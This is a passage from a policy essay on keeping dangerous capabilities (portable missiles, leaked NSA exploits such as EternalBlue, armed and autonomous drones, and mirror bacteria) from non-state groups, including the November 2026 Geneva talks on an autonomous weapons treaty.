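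The campaign against unsecured portable missiles began after November 2002, when al-Qaeda fired two at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and missed. The United States paid other governments to destroy surplus missiles and guard the rest, and in 2006 it set up a task force under the State Department. According to a US government editorial carried by VOA, this work destroyed nearly 33,000 missiles in cooperation with more than thirty countries. The later official figure of more than 41,000 also includes anti-tank missiles, according to a passage quoted in Code and Dagger's *US Says It's Destroyed 40,000+ MANPADS, Global Threat Remains*.

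Exporting states also agreed on guidelines for sales. A seller should check that the buyer can protect the missiles, forbid the buyer to pass them on, and make sure the buyer disposes of old ones before receiving more. The buyer should store the missiles separately from the gripstocks, the reusable handles that fire them, so that a thief would have to break into two places to get both. Most exporters, including China, belong to organisations that have adopted such rules, but exporters apply them unevenly. Schroeder thinks that fully applying these and a few other controls would have prevented most of the recent diversions in the Middle East and North Africa, or made them less dangerous.

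Portable missile attacks on civil aircraft rose from eight in the 1970s to 21 in the 1980s and 29 in the 1990s, then fell to seven in the following decade. By June 2026, none had succeeded for 18 years. The controls can explain only part of the decline. Of the 29 attacks in the 1990s, 21 happened in wars left over from the Cold War or connected with the Soviet Union's break-up, and Angola's war ended in 2002, before the campaign had properly begun. Airlines have also learned to avoid war zones. On the other hand, the looting of Libya's stocks could easily have reversed the decline, but so far it has not.

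The count also leaves out larger missiles. In 2014 a missile from a vehicle-mounted launcher that Russia had supplied to separatists in Ukraine brought down a Malaysia Airlines jet, killing 298 people. That is more than a quarter of the number killed in all 65 attacks with portable missiles.

States are still supplying armed groups. Since 2023 the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force fighting Sudan's army, have appeared in photographs and videos with at least eight models of portable missile. They took some from army depots. But one model, the Chinese FN-16, had never been seen outside government hands before, and Schroeder thinks it very likely that a state supplied it or helped with the purchase. UN investigators found allegations that the United Arab Emirates had sent weapons, including anti-aircraft missiles, to be credible. The Emirates deny the allegations. The US State Department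 told the Small Arms Survey that it knew of no outside efforts to stop missiles reaching Sudan beyond the extension of a UN arms embargo.

Iran has armed proxies with portable missiles before, and it may soon have more to supply them. In July 2026 it was waiting for the first of up to 400 Chinese-made launchers, according to *Iran to get Chinese shoulder-launched missile systems in weeks, sources say* (Irish and Saul, 2026).

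Withholding portable missiles can leave people without a defence against air attack. In Syria, the United States refused to give them to rebels whose towns Assad's air force was bombing, because it feared that jihadists would get them. The refusal did the American government no harm but may have harmed Syrian civilians. Other suppliers provided some missiles, and smuggled Chinese ones had appeared among the rebels by 2013. Dozens of the rebels' missiles failed to work, so these supplies gave them a poor defence while adding to the loose missiles in the region. A state's own army rarely faces this conflict between restraint and defence, because the export rules let it keep every missile it can guard.

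### The leak of 2017

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will repair it, or keep quiet and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into computers. A stolen exploit is harder to deal with than a stolen missile because the thief can make any number of copies.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that researchers attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft had issued a patch a month before the release, apparently after a warning from the agency, but many organisations had not installed it. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

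On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers, locking files and demanding money. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments and operations. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.

NotPetya followed in June. It spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It demanded a ransom, but victims who paid could not recover their files. A White House estimate put the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, which let it into machines that already had Microsoft's patch, so the leak caused only part of that damage.

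The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. States were therefore probably behind the two most expensive attacks that resulted from the leak, and they could have developed their own tools, though perhaps not as good or as soon. The attacks show how much harm a lost government tool can do, but they are weak evidence of how much such a tool helps criminals.

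Later crimes are better evidence on that point. By early 2018 criminals had used EternalBlue to help build Smominru, a network of more than half a million hijacked computers that mined cryptocurrency. The security firm Proofpoint estimated the proceeds at a few million dollars. In this case a non-state group did get a capability from a state, but used it for something much less harmful than NotPetya.

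Spies can also lose control of a tool just by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have observed an attack that used the tools and copied them.

A case from 2026 involves Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones through 23 software flaws. CyberScoop reported that researchers had traced it from a customer of a spyware company to suspected Russian spies and then to Chinese criminals. It passed between them in less than a year. Google's researchers could not say how it had changed hands but saw signs of a market in "second hand" exploits, according to CSO Online's *Coruna iOS exploit kit moved from spy tool to mass criminal campaign* (2026). The security firm iVerify estimated that about 42,000 devices were compromised, according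 to Particle.news' *Google Details 'Coruna' iPhone Exploit Kit*.

Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reported that a hacking kit may have begun as an American government tool. The evidence is indirect and includes the quality of the code and signs that English speakers wrote it. In a separate case, Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing exploits meant for the US government and its allies and selling them to a Russian broker.

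### Whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to get a software flaw fixed or keep it secret. It published the rules in November 2017, partly in response to the charge that attackers had used flaws the government had withheld, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.

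An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. A board weighs the flaw's value for spying or police work against the danger to the product's users. It considers how many people rely on the software, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely others are to find the same flaw. Its members come from the intelligence agencies, the FBI, and departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want the flaw fixed. If the board votes for disclosure, the government tells the maker within seven business days when possible, as EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) explains.

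The board can also choose an intermediate option, such as limiting which agencies may use the flaw and how. Some flaws never reach the board. Exceptions go through the National Security Council, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, and a secrecy agreement with a foreign partner or a company that sells exploits can stop the government from disclosing a flaw. Such agreements leave a serious gap if private firms supply many of the tools.

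Officials say they already give up a great deal. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes one as saying, when the rules came out, "We have given up some really exquisite capabilities." The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) reports a similar defence from Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. He said that Britain releases more than 90 per cent of the flaws it discovers but must keep "some tools" for intelligence work. That percentage offers limited reassurance, because an agency will want to keep the most powerful flaws, and EternalBlue was one of the few the NSA had kept. The first public American figures, for 2023, listed 39 disclosed flaws but did not include the number the government had retained.

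The best argument for keeping a software flaw secret is that nobody else may ever find it. In that case, disclosing it prevents no attack, and the government loses a way of watching terrorists or weapons smugglers. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated in 2017 that outsiders find around 6 per cent of them within a year. Trey Herr and colleagues at Harvard, using other data, estimated 15 to 20 per cent. Both estimates predate AI tools that search for flaws, which should make rediscovery more likely and weaken the case for secrecy.

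Even if others rarely rediscover a flaw, they can still steal it. An agency that keeps a flaw secret for five years has to keep its staff, contractors and computers secure throughout, and the NSA failed to do so. Not every operation against terrorists needs a secret flaw, either. In 2016 American military hackers wrecked much of Islamic State's online propaganda network, reportedly getting in partly through ordinary phishing emails.

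Governments can reasonably keep a few flaws secret for a short time, particularly in products that the public rarely uses. Keeping a Windows flaw secret is much harder to justify, because the state's own hospitals and companies depend on Windows.

### When outsiders can make the capability themselves

Securing or destroying state stocks works as long as those stocks are the main source. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group has a 10 per cent chance of stealing a weapon from a state and no chance of making one. Destroying the stock removes the whole danger, even if the state also gives up a means of defence. If the group also has a 30 per cent chance of making the weapon itself, destroying the stock lowers the risk only from 40 per cent to 30. If the lost defence would have halved the harm from an attack, destroying the stock raises the expected harm by half.

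Non-state groups are still far from being able to do without state stocks of enriched uranium. They are less dependent on states for portable missiles, since a group that cannot get one may be able to threaten aircraft with a drone from a shop. Criminal hackers largely no longer need state tools. They write their own, buy stolen passwords and exploit flaws that makers repaired months ago, and in 2026 many began using AI agents. They would continue to operate even if every intelligence agency gave up its whole stock of hacking tools and disclosed the software flaws it holds. Disclosure would still be worthwhile, because a government that discloses a flaw also gets it repaired in its own computers.

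## Armed drones and the proposed ban on autonomous weapons

In 2010 only a few governments had armed drones, and rebel groups had little hope of bombing their enemies from the air. Electronics firms then began selling small camera drones by the million, and armed groups learned to attach explosives to them.

Drones are an imperfect test of restraint because no major government gave them up, though some limited exports of the largest models. Campaigners have spent more than a decade seeking a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents argue that terrorists would ignore such a treaty, while law-abiding states would lose the protection these weapons provide. Armed groups' use of drones is the best evidence so far on whether the opponents are right.

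### How armed groups got their drones

Islamic State was the first armed group to bomb its enemies from drones day after day. In October 2016 Kurdish soldiers in northern Iraq recovered one of its model aircraft, which blew up as they examined it, killing two of them and wounding two French soldiers. During the battle for Mosul that winter, the group dropped grenades on Iraqi troops from quadcopters, the four-rotor drones that hobbyists use for photography. Its workshops fitted the drones with a release mechanism and the grenades with plastic tail fins to make them fall straight. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special forces, later said that the Iraqi advance almost stopped one day when 70 drones were in the air.

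The group bought these drones on the consumer market. Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center traced its purchases of drones and parts to at least sixteen companies in seven countries. In 2017 the leading manufacturer, DJI of China, programmed its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria, but users could bypass the restriction. Jammers and air strikes on the workshops did more than this restriction to end the campaign.

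The Houthis, the movement that has held Yemen's capital since 2014, have flown drones much further, with Iran's support. Their later models can fly well over 1,000 kilometres. In January 2022 they killed three people in an attack on Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles. In July 2024 one of their drones reached Tel Aviv and killed a man in his flat, and in September 2025 another wounded about twenty people in the Israeli resort of Eilat. The Houthis assemble many of their drones in Yemen, using smuggled engines and electronics, some of them ordinary commercial products from Europe and China. Iran provided designs, training and the parts that are hardest to buy, and UN investigators found that one early Houthi model was virtually identical to an Iranian one.

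Mexico's drug cartels buy their own drones, both camera drones and the larger models that farmers use to spray crops. Reported drone attacks by cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, then reached 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures from the Washington think tank CSIS cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). Better reporting may explain part of this fiftyfold increase, but hardly all of it.

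A group that buys drones must still learn to use them under fire. Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars supply this tacit knowledge, including how to work in battlefield conditions, evade countermeasures and fit a new weapon into existing tactics. In July 2025 the trade press reported that Ukrainian counter-intelligence was investigating men linked to Latin American cartels who had allegedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. Drone attacks in Mexico had multiplied well before these reports, so the cartels probably learned most of what they know at home. Kempkey and colleagues also point out that so far only human skill has spread this way, not knowledge of AI.

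Syrian insurgents used all of these routes. The coalition that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 had a drone unit that built its own aircraft, largely from commercial parts, and used them against army vehicles and officers during the advance on Aleppo. American newspapers reported that Ukrainian intelligence had sent the rebels about twenty operators and 150 drones a few weeks earlier. The unit already existed, so it is unclear how much this help mattered.

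Thirteen police officers died in Colombia in August 2025 when guerrillas attacked their helicopter. Officials said the guerrillas used an explosive drone. If that is right, a cheap aircraft was enough for an attack that would once have required a portable missile.

The worst toll in 2026 was in Sudan. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths there during the year. That figure includes strikes by both the Sudanese army and its enemy, the Rapid Support Forces, so it does not show the share caused by the non-state force alone. The Rapid Support Forces have small drones and long-range models, the latter apparently made in China, which researchers identified in satellite pictures of an airport the force controls. Investigators suspect the United Arab Emirates of supplying them, which the Emirates deny.

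### What export limits on large drones achieved

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. This voluntary agreement now has 35 members, which are supposed to refuse almost every sale of an unmanned craft that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The rule covered large armed drones such as the American Reaper, although nobody had these in mind in 1987.

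The United States therefore refused to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern governments, including Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. All three bought them from China, which has never joined the regime. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted eighteen countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, eleven of them from China. Turkey is a member, but its best-selling armed drone carries only about 150 kilograms, so the strict rule does not apply to it. Iran sold or gave drones to governments that could not buy elsewhere.

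In the earlier test, *s*, the share of the supply that others replace, was close to one in this case. American restraint delayed some buyers and left them with inferior equipment. Jordan, apparently disappointed with its Chinese drones, put them up for sale in 2019. But American restraint did not keep armed drones out of the region, and the US government gradually dropped it. In 2020 it stopped applying the presumption of refusal to slower drones, and in 2025 it decided to treat large drones much like crewed aircraft for export.

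The limits had little direct effect on terrorists. A large drone needs a runway, a maintenance crew and often a satellite link, so a group in hiding could hardly use a stolen one. Non-state forces got these aircraft from sponsors, including some customers the United States had refused. According to UN investigators, the Emirates flew Chinese drones in Libya to support the commander Khalifa Haftar, who was fighting the internationally recognised government.

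American officials who wanted to relax the rules argued that a country that sells drones can attach conditions to the sale and monitor how the buyer uses the drones. The argument is reasonable, but such conditions are not very reliable. French protective equipment has turned up on Emirati-made armoured vehicles in Sudan, despite a European arms embargo on the country.

No comparable limit covers the small quadcopters that Islamic State and the cartels used. Governments could hardly have imposed one without shutting down a civilian industry that serves farmers, surveyors and photographers.

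### The open letter of 2015 and its critics

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter about autonomous weapons. More than 1,000 people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, had signed it before it was published, and several thousand AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it. The signatories predicted that if any major military power pressed ahead with such weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

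The signatories reasoned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or costly materials, so every significant army could mass-produce them cheaply. They expected the weapons to reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Meselson had feared that others would copy American germ weapons, whereas the signatories of the 2015 letter worried mainly about quantity. Their comparison of autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov fits that worry. Village gunsmiths in Pakistan can copy the rifle by hand, but it spread around the world mainly because governments manufactured tens of millions, gave them to allies and lost track of many.

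Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, replied in an essay on Kurzweil's website. He considered the ban as unrealistic as giving up nuclear weapons would have been at the height of the Cold War. He argued that states would keep working on the technology in secret for fear that others were doing the same, and that it was irrational to expect a terrorist or a disturbed lone attacker to respect an agreement. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, also opposed a ban, arguing that lawful states would lose weapons that could protect their soldiers and civilians, while their less scrupulous enemies would ignore it.

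The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh and the physicist Max Tegmark, who all supported the letter, answered this kind of criticism in August 2015. They argued that a few home-made drones could not threaten a major power, and that what mattered was preventing the mass production of effective weapons. They did not claim that terrorists would comply with a ban. A ban on offensive weapons would also leave states free to build autonomous defences against machines, such as systems that shoot down incoming drones.

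Wallace's argument therefore depends on two disputed claims, that terrorists could build dangerous autonomous weapons without relying on any army's production line and that the treaty would take away what would stop them.

The parties also need to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Government experts in Geneva have worked on a definition for years, and their draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This description excludes a quadcopter whose pilot watches a screen and presses a button, as well as almost all the drones that Islamic State and the cartels flew, but it includes ship's guns that find and fire at incoming missiles by themselves, which navies have had since about 1980.

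It is uncertain whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon against people. In 2021, UN investigators wrote that Turkish-made drones capable of attacking without contact with an operator had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but they did not show that the drones were operating in that mode. In 2026, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross still could not confirm any use, Swissinfo reported from a press conference in Geneva. Campaigners say that armies have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. The question is very hard for outsiders to settle because a drone that chose its own target leaves the same wreckage as one steered by a pilot.

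### What a workshop can make and what still needs a factory

In January 2018 thirteen home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. They had small petrol engines and frames of wood and tape, and steered themselves by satellite navigation to preset coordinates. Russia said its forces shot down seven and took control of the other six, and that nobody was hurt. The attack fits what Russell, Tegmark and Walsh had written, since the rebels could build a small number of crude aircraft and an alert major power could stop all of them.

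Home-built drones have improved a great deal since then. The standard weapon of the war in Ukraine is a small racing drone that a pilot wearing a video headset flies into a vehicle or trench. It costs a few hundred dollars and carries a kilogram or two of explosive. Ukrainian volunteers have assembled thousands at home. Someone who can solder can learn to build one in days, though learning to fly it well takes longer.

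But the volunteers assemble drones from motors, batteries, cameras and control boards made mostly in Chinese factories, and China began restricting exports of some of these parts in 2023. An army that needs millions of drones a year is vulnerable to such restrictions. A terrorist cell that wants twenty can buy the same parts from a hobby shop, and no government could distinguish its order from a hobbyist's. Such a cell would probably find explosives and reliable detonators harder to get than the drone.

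Building long-range drones, and building them in large numbers, still depends on industry. A drone that can carry a useful warhead 1,000 kilometres needs a dependable engine and navigation that works when the defender jams satellite signals. The Houthis still import these parts after a decade of war. Russia launches hundreds of long-range drones at Ukraine on some nights, which no armed group can do without state support.

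Autonomy is the component that spreads most easily, because it is largely software. Ukrainian and Russian firms sell small modules that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, so jamming no longer protects the target. Finding the target without a pilot takes further software, but programs that recognise people and vehicles in video are free to download and run on cheap computers. A skilled amateur could probably combine these into a weapon that attacks any person it sees in a certain area. An army that had to justify each strike would be reluctant to use such a weapon because it would make mistakes, but those mistakes wouldn't matter to a terrorist who wanted to kill people at random.

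This weakens the open letter's argument. Its signatories hoped to stop mass production before the weapons reached terrorists, and they assumed that the weapons would leave the factory complete. If a group can buy the aircraft in a shop and download the rest, a ban on military production does not stop it. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, told NPR in November 2026 that some autonomous weapons are already "easy to purchase or even to create", including for individuals and criminal groups. Hehir was arguing for a treaty to be agreed quickly, but Wallace used much the same premise in 2015 to argue that a treaty would fail.

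Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 also undermined the claim that home-made drones cannot threaten a major power at all. Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in wooden cabins on lorries, drove them deep into Russia, and used them to attack several bases. Ukraine said that it hit 41 aircraft, including strategic bombers, while American officials estimated about half as many. The drones were cheap and ran on open-source flight software.

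A government spent eighteen months planning that operation. A terrorist group would have fewer explosives and would find the smuggling and secrecy much harder than building the drones. Still, the operation shows that the limits on small-drone attacks are no longer mainly technical. In January 2024, a single drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Such attacks hurt a major power but do not come near to defeating it. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh are still right on that narrower point, but a city whose police have no jammers remains vulnerable.

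The letter's argument still holds for attacks meant to kill on a large scale, where mass production matters most. An attack with 10,000 piloted drones needs something like a small army, because each drone needs a pilot. Russell has often warned that autonomy removes this limit, because one person could release as many weapons as he could buy. No group could assemble 10,000 armed drones in a workshop without attracting notice, but it might buy them or receive them from a sponsor if several armies were stockpiling them by the million.

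### Whether defence needs autonomous weapons

The cheapest defence against a small drone is to jam the radio link between the drone and its pilot. Jammers weakened Islamic State's drone campaign in Mosul, and police forces can buy them. They don't work against a drone that can fly without the link, so they become less useful as drones become more autonomous. Nets, cages and shotguns still work against autonomous drones, but only close to whatever they protect.

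Shooting down drones with ordinary air-defence missiles is very expensive. In the Red Sea, the US Navy fired missiles costing around two million dollars each at Houthi drones that cost a small fraction of that. Ukraine has turned instead to interceptors, small, fast drones that cost a few thousand dollars and ram the attacking drone. A human pilot usually guides the interceptor most of the way, and software often handles the final approach, which is too fast for many pilots. Against a large swarm, there would not be enough pilots, or enough time for them to approve each interception.

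Wallace was therefore right that defence against drones increasingly requires autonomous weapons. But those weapons attack machines, and most proposed treaties would permit them. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). An interceptor that rams drones does not target people, and with careful engineering humans could adequately understand, predict and control it.

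A weapon that selects human targets by itself would add little to this defence. To stop a drone attack at its source, a government has to find the pilots or the workshop through intelligence and police work, and a human can then decide whether to strike. An autonomous weapon would be poorly suited to picking out the attackers, because cartel members and insurgents live among civilians and dress like them.

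Defensive and offensive drones cannot be fully separated. A drone that can ram another drone can ram a person after a change of software, and no inspector could rule out that change by looking at the aircraft. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rival armies, since either side could cheat overnight. It matters less for terrorists, whom nobody expects to inspect. Defensive systems also make errors, and restricting them to targeting machines does not protect the people inside those machines. In 2003, American Patriot batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen.

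On the earlier test, *q* is fairly high for crude autonomous drones and low for large numbers of good ones. The treaty that the open letter proposed would keep *f*, the share of harm that a lost defence would have prevented, close to zero, so *D* would be small whether *q* is high or low. But a wider ban on every weapon able to fire without human approval would remove the best protection against swarms just as swarms became practical.

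What such a treaty would achieve depends on which states joined it. The governments that have supplied armed groups with drones include Iran and, by many accounts, the United Arab Emirates. Austria and New Zealand supply no such groups, so a promise from either would not reduce *p*.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal. In September 2026 their expert group adopted a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls "significantly watered down". Even so, a record number of states backed negotiations on binding rules. The five-yearly review conference,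 which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide whether to begin those negotiations.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and about a dozen against. During the conference, the coalition recorded 98 states that supported a treaty or were open to one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push. Some supporters wanted to finish the treaty within a year, but more backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028.

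China and Iran were also willing to accept a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. If they meant it, their support mattered more than that of a dozen small states, because China makes most of the world's consumer drones and Iran arms the Houthis. But both could expect Russia to block the proposal, so they could agree to it without expecting to have to comply.

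Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats as saying that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument". The *Guardian* counted France and Germany among the countries that resisted.

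The opponents' stated reasons had little to do with terrorists. Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The majority answered that governments wrote those laws for human decisions, not automated targeting. Military competition probably mattered at least as much as law. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before, and Russia and Ukraine are each trying to build drones the other cannot jam.

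Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back on the last night. The majority first gave up the word "protocol" and then offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

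The deal came an hour later, on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the deal a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted it. Løvold considers the mandate empty because Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text at the end. Løvold's view seems more realistic, though a detailed draft could help states that decide to negotiate elsewhere.

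The Mine Ban Treaty is a precedent for negotiating a ban on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Convention's members agreed to only weak limits on antipersonnel mines in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a complete ban a year later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the *Guardian* that fifteen months is enough to negotiate a treaty.

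A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia, Israel and Turkey would leave out many of the main producers. Several large producers of mines have also not joined the mine ban, yet the trade in mines has almost disappeared. A similar treaty might make sponsors more reluctant to give armed groups drones that choose their own human targets. But many of the parts in an autonomous drone, unlike a mine, have civilian uses, so a group without a sponsor could still buy them.

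## Mirror bacteria: research stopped before anyone had the result

Mirror bacteria don't exist yet, whereas camera drones were already on sale when governments began to discuss autonomous weapons. In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, called for an end to work on them. They expected success to be at least a decade away. This is the nearest thing to a real test of Joy's proposal that researchers should give up certain kinds of knowledge before it does harm.

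### Cells built from reversed molecules

Many molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can make the reversed versions, and some may be useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a complete cell made of reversed molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, so somebody would have to build it.

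A mirror cell should work as well as an ordinary one, but other organisms might not recognise it. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala explained in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Immune systems detect bacteria with receptors that fit ordinary bacterial molecules but might not fit reversed ones. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror cell, and many microbes that eat bacteria might leave it alone. The cell could still feed itself, because some common nutrients have no left or right form.

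### The warning of December 2024 and what followed

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* alongside a technical report of almost 300 pages. The 38 authors could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most had doubted this at first. They concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. They made no exception for organisms designed to die outside the laboratory, because accidents happen and someone else could remove the safeguards.

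One of the authors, the geneticist George Church, had earlier promoted the idea. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, he and Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life would be safely cut off from the rest of nature. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota describes a similar change of mind. This scientist had worked on one part of the problem, with no training in ecology or medicine, and nobody had been responsible for pointing out the dangers. The geneticist writes that science regulated itself in this case but was lucky to do so.

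Governments funded some of the early work. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a report by the Geneva foundation GESDA on a meeting it held, names the US National Science Foundation, China's equivalent and the European Commission as funders. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports that some projects received public money as recently as 2019, and that no known group is now trying to make a mirror organism.

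The warning led to a meeting of experts convened by the British government's science office in January 2025, and to conferences in Paris in June and Manchester in September. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, a paper on detecting mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells. These endorsements draw heavily on the original technical report, so they are weaker confirmation than the same number of independent assessments would be.

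GESDA also asked who funds the warnings about mirror bacteria, and linked much of the recent campaign to philanthropies and networks concerned with human extinction and the distant future. Those links are a fair reason to ask whose priorities have shaped the debate, but they don't show that the biology is wrong. Other funders have contributed too. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, by Gillum and Daemmrich, describes a Washington workshop that one of the US National Institutes of Health helped fund.

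So far the restraint is almost entirely voluntary. In mid-2026 a formal moratorium and a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention were still proposals. A Carnegie Endowment working group is drafting recommendations. Early in 2026, participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative estimated a 45 per cent chance that, by the end of 2030, American, EU or British agencies would place mirror biology under their rules for research open to misuse. Those rules would require only extra review, which might not amount to a ban.

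### Why a small group needs others to go first

The objection to restraint assumes that a terrorist group can get a capability without help from those who abstain. For mirror bacteria, this is very unlikely at present. A senior physical scientist at RAND argues in the other letter in Issues in Science and Technology that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do the long and expensive foundational research themselves, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them".

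James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and was one of the 38 authors, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that synthetic biologists mostly expect the first mirror bacterium to take another ten to thirty years. He said that creating one, starting from current knowledge, might cost $500 million to $1 billion. By comparison, al-Qaeda's germ project had a few thousand dollars and Aum Shinrikyo had millions.

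Money would not be enough to build a mirror cell, either. Chemists still can't make some of its most complicated parts, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary living cell entirely from lifeless ingredients. Many laboratories would have to work on these problems for years and publish their results along the way. A terrorist group can't hire a whole field of scientists, and the tacit knowledge they gain from such work is hard to acquire in secret.

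Research is much cheaper to repeat than to do the first time. The Alberta team could rebuild horsepox cheaply because other virologists had already sequenced its genome and developed the methods. A first mirror bacterium could likewise make later ones easier to build. Adamala and colleagues warn that others could copy the construction methods, perhaps without safeguards.

On the earlier test, the chance that a group succeeds by its own efforts (*q*) is close to zero as long as nobody does the foundational work. Abstaining also gives up little protection. The authors doubt that any countermeasure could work across whole ecosystems, and scientists can study the most promising ones without a mirror cell. The extra harm that restraint causes (*D*) is therefore very small.

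The weakness is *s*, the share of the supply that others would replace, because one laboratory that finished the work and published it would undo the restraint of all the rest. Almost every institution that can do the research therefore has to comply, but terrorists do not have to. These institutions are few, and most depend on grants.

### Which steps to stop

Adamala and colleagues would leave most of the surrounding science alone.

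| Work | What the authors recommend |
|---|---|
| Projects meant to create a mirror organism | Do not permit or fund them |
| A full mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent their production |
| Purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring them |
| Individual mirror molecules for research and drugs | Continue without new restrictions |
| Most work on building ordinary cells from scratch | Continue |
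| Studies of immune responses and detection methods | Consider them, openly and without making mirror cells |

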